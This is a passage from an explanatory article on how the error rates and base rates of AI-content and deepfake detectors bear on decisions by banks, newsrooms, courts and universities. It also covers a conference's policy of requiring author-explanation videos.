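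For a bank that recognises customers by voice, a missed clone does much more harm than a false alarm, but clones are probably rare among its calls. Suppose 100 of a million callers use a cloned voice, and the bank's detector is as good as the one in the university example. It flags 90 clones and 9,999 genuine callers. More than 99% of the flags are wrong, but they may still be worth acting on. If each flagged caller answers another security question that takes two minutes, the bank spends about 330 hours of calls to catch 90 thieves.

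Actual speech detectors are likely to do worse over the phone. With a false positive rate of 15%, the bank would stop 150,000 genuine callers, and might as well ask everyone moving a large sum for a second proof of identity. It could also phone the customer back on a number it already has. A pass shouldn't reassure the bank either, since the 10 missed clones would also pass. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still let people move a lot of money with only a voiceprint.

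The ASVspoof organisers gave the two errors a relative weight of 1.9, which would fit a service where one attempt in 20 is fake and accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a customer. At a bank, perhaps only one call in 10,000 is fake, so a system that scores well by this measure may be badly tuned for it.

### Newsrooms and criminal courts

A newsroom usually wants to know whether it can treat a clip as genuine, so its more dangerous mistake is to accept a fake. If publishing a fake is ten times as bad as holding back a genuine clip, the newsroom should publish only when it is at least 91% sure that the clip is genuine.

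Hany Farid, one of the specialists who examined the Moss clip, estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). If a clip starts with a 50% chance of being fake and passes a detector with an equal error rate of 15%, the chance falls to 15%, which is still too high to publish. If the clip comes from a source whose material is fake only 5% of the time, the chance is already lower than that before the detector is used, and a pass lowers it to about 1%.

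Waiting can also do harm. In February 2026 a Tomahawk missile struck an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Iran released video as evidence that the missile was American, while President Trump at first suggested that it might have belonged to another country. A newsroom that dismissed a genuine video of such an event would help whoever was responsible deny it. But newsrooms can publish a clip with their doubts about it, as reporters did with the Moss recording. A detector can prompt that kind of reporting but can't replace finding the person who made the recording.

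In a criminal trial, a detector that is far too weak to help convict someone might still be good enough to acquit them, because the defence only has to raise a reasonable doubt. Suppose again that one disputed recording in five is fake, and that the detector has an equal error rate of 15%. If the recording passes, the chance that it is fake drops to about 4%. A prosecutor whose whole case rests on the recording would then meet Blackstone's 91% but not Franklin's 99%. If the detector flags the recording, the chance rises to about 59%, which should leave any juror with a reasonable doubt.

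These figures hold only if the error rates apply to the recording in dispute, and no validation study has yet shown that for speech. The prosecution can make a stronger case by producing the original recorder. Under the earlier assumptions, a matching log on the device lowers the chance of a fake to about 0.6%, low enough to meet even Franklin's standard.

Checking earlier would also help. In the Texas case, an informant's false audiovisual evidence led to an innocent person's indictment, so the harm came long before any trial. Before charging anyone, police and prosecutors could use a detector to decide which recordings need closer examination, since a false flag at that stage only adds some work. It wouldn't be safe to skip the examination just because a recording passed.

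### Estimates for a whole population

Sometimes an institution only needs to know how common AI content is. It can then correct for the detector's errors without deciding which flags are wrong:

base rate = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example with 100 AI essays, the detector flagged 189 of 10,000, or 1.89%. Subtracting 1% and dividing by 89% gives 1%, the true share of AI essays, even though more than half of the flags were wrong. A university could use such an estimate to decide whether to change its assignments, without accusing anyone.

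When AI use is rare, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed false positive rate. If the real rate were 1.5%, the detector would flag about 239 essays, and the formula would put AI use at 1.6% instead of the true 1%. If AI had written 30% of the essays, the same mistake would give an estimate of 30.4%. Detectors can therefore measure widespread AI use quite well, but not very rare use. Researchers have used them to estimate how common AI use is in newspapers and admissions essays.

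### Testing the person

An institution can avoid some of these problems by checking whether a person understands the work they submit. The ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, is trying this for its 2027 meeting. Its organisers worry that AI lets people produce papers on important problems without being able to explain them, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and the public list for 2027 has 1,665.

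STOC allows authors to use AI, and its call for papers requires them to disclose any substantial use. Every listed author must be human and may appear on at most five submissions. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the results and the ideas behind the proofs. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with the slides and editing, but not an AI presenter. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn.

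Requiring authors to explain their proofs in a talk largely removes the need to detect AI writing. An author who used AI for every line but understands the proof can pass, as the organisers intend. But someone who understands a proof may explain it badly, especially in a second language, and someone who doesn't may rehearse an AI-written script. Although the organisers say they still judge mainly the paper, reviewers may reject it for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. A good paper can therefore be rejected because its author speaks poorly.

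The ban on AI presenters also brings back a detection problem, because reviewers may have to tell a real person on video from a generated one. The organisers have some protection because submissions carry the authors' names, and the conference expects authors whose papers are accepted to present them and answer questions in Atlanta in June 2027. A live conversation is a better test than a recording because each question can build on the previous answer.

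Watching every STOC video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 programme committee members, so STOC doesn't require reviewers to watch them. Similarly, a university would need 2,500 hours to hold fifteen-minute interviews about all 10,000 essays, but only about 47 hours to interview the 189 students whose essays were flagged.

Interviewing only flagged students puts all the burden on those whose style resembles AI writing. A university could also interview some students at random, which would make an invitation less of an accusation. Random interviews would show how often unflagged students fail to explain their essays, which the university needs to know before it can treat a poor interview as evidence against anyone.
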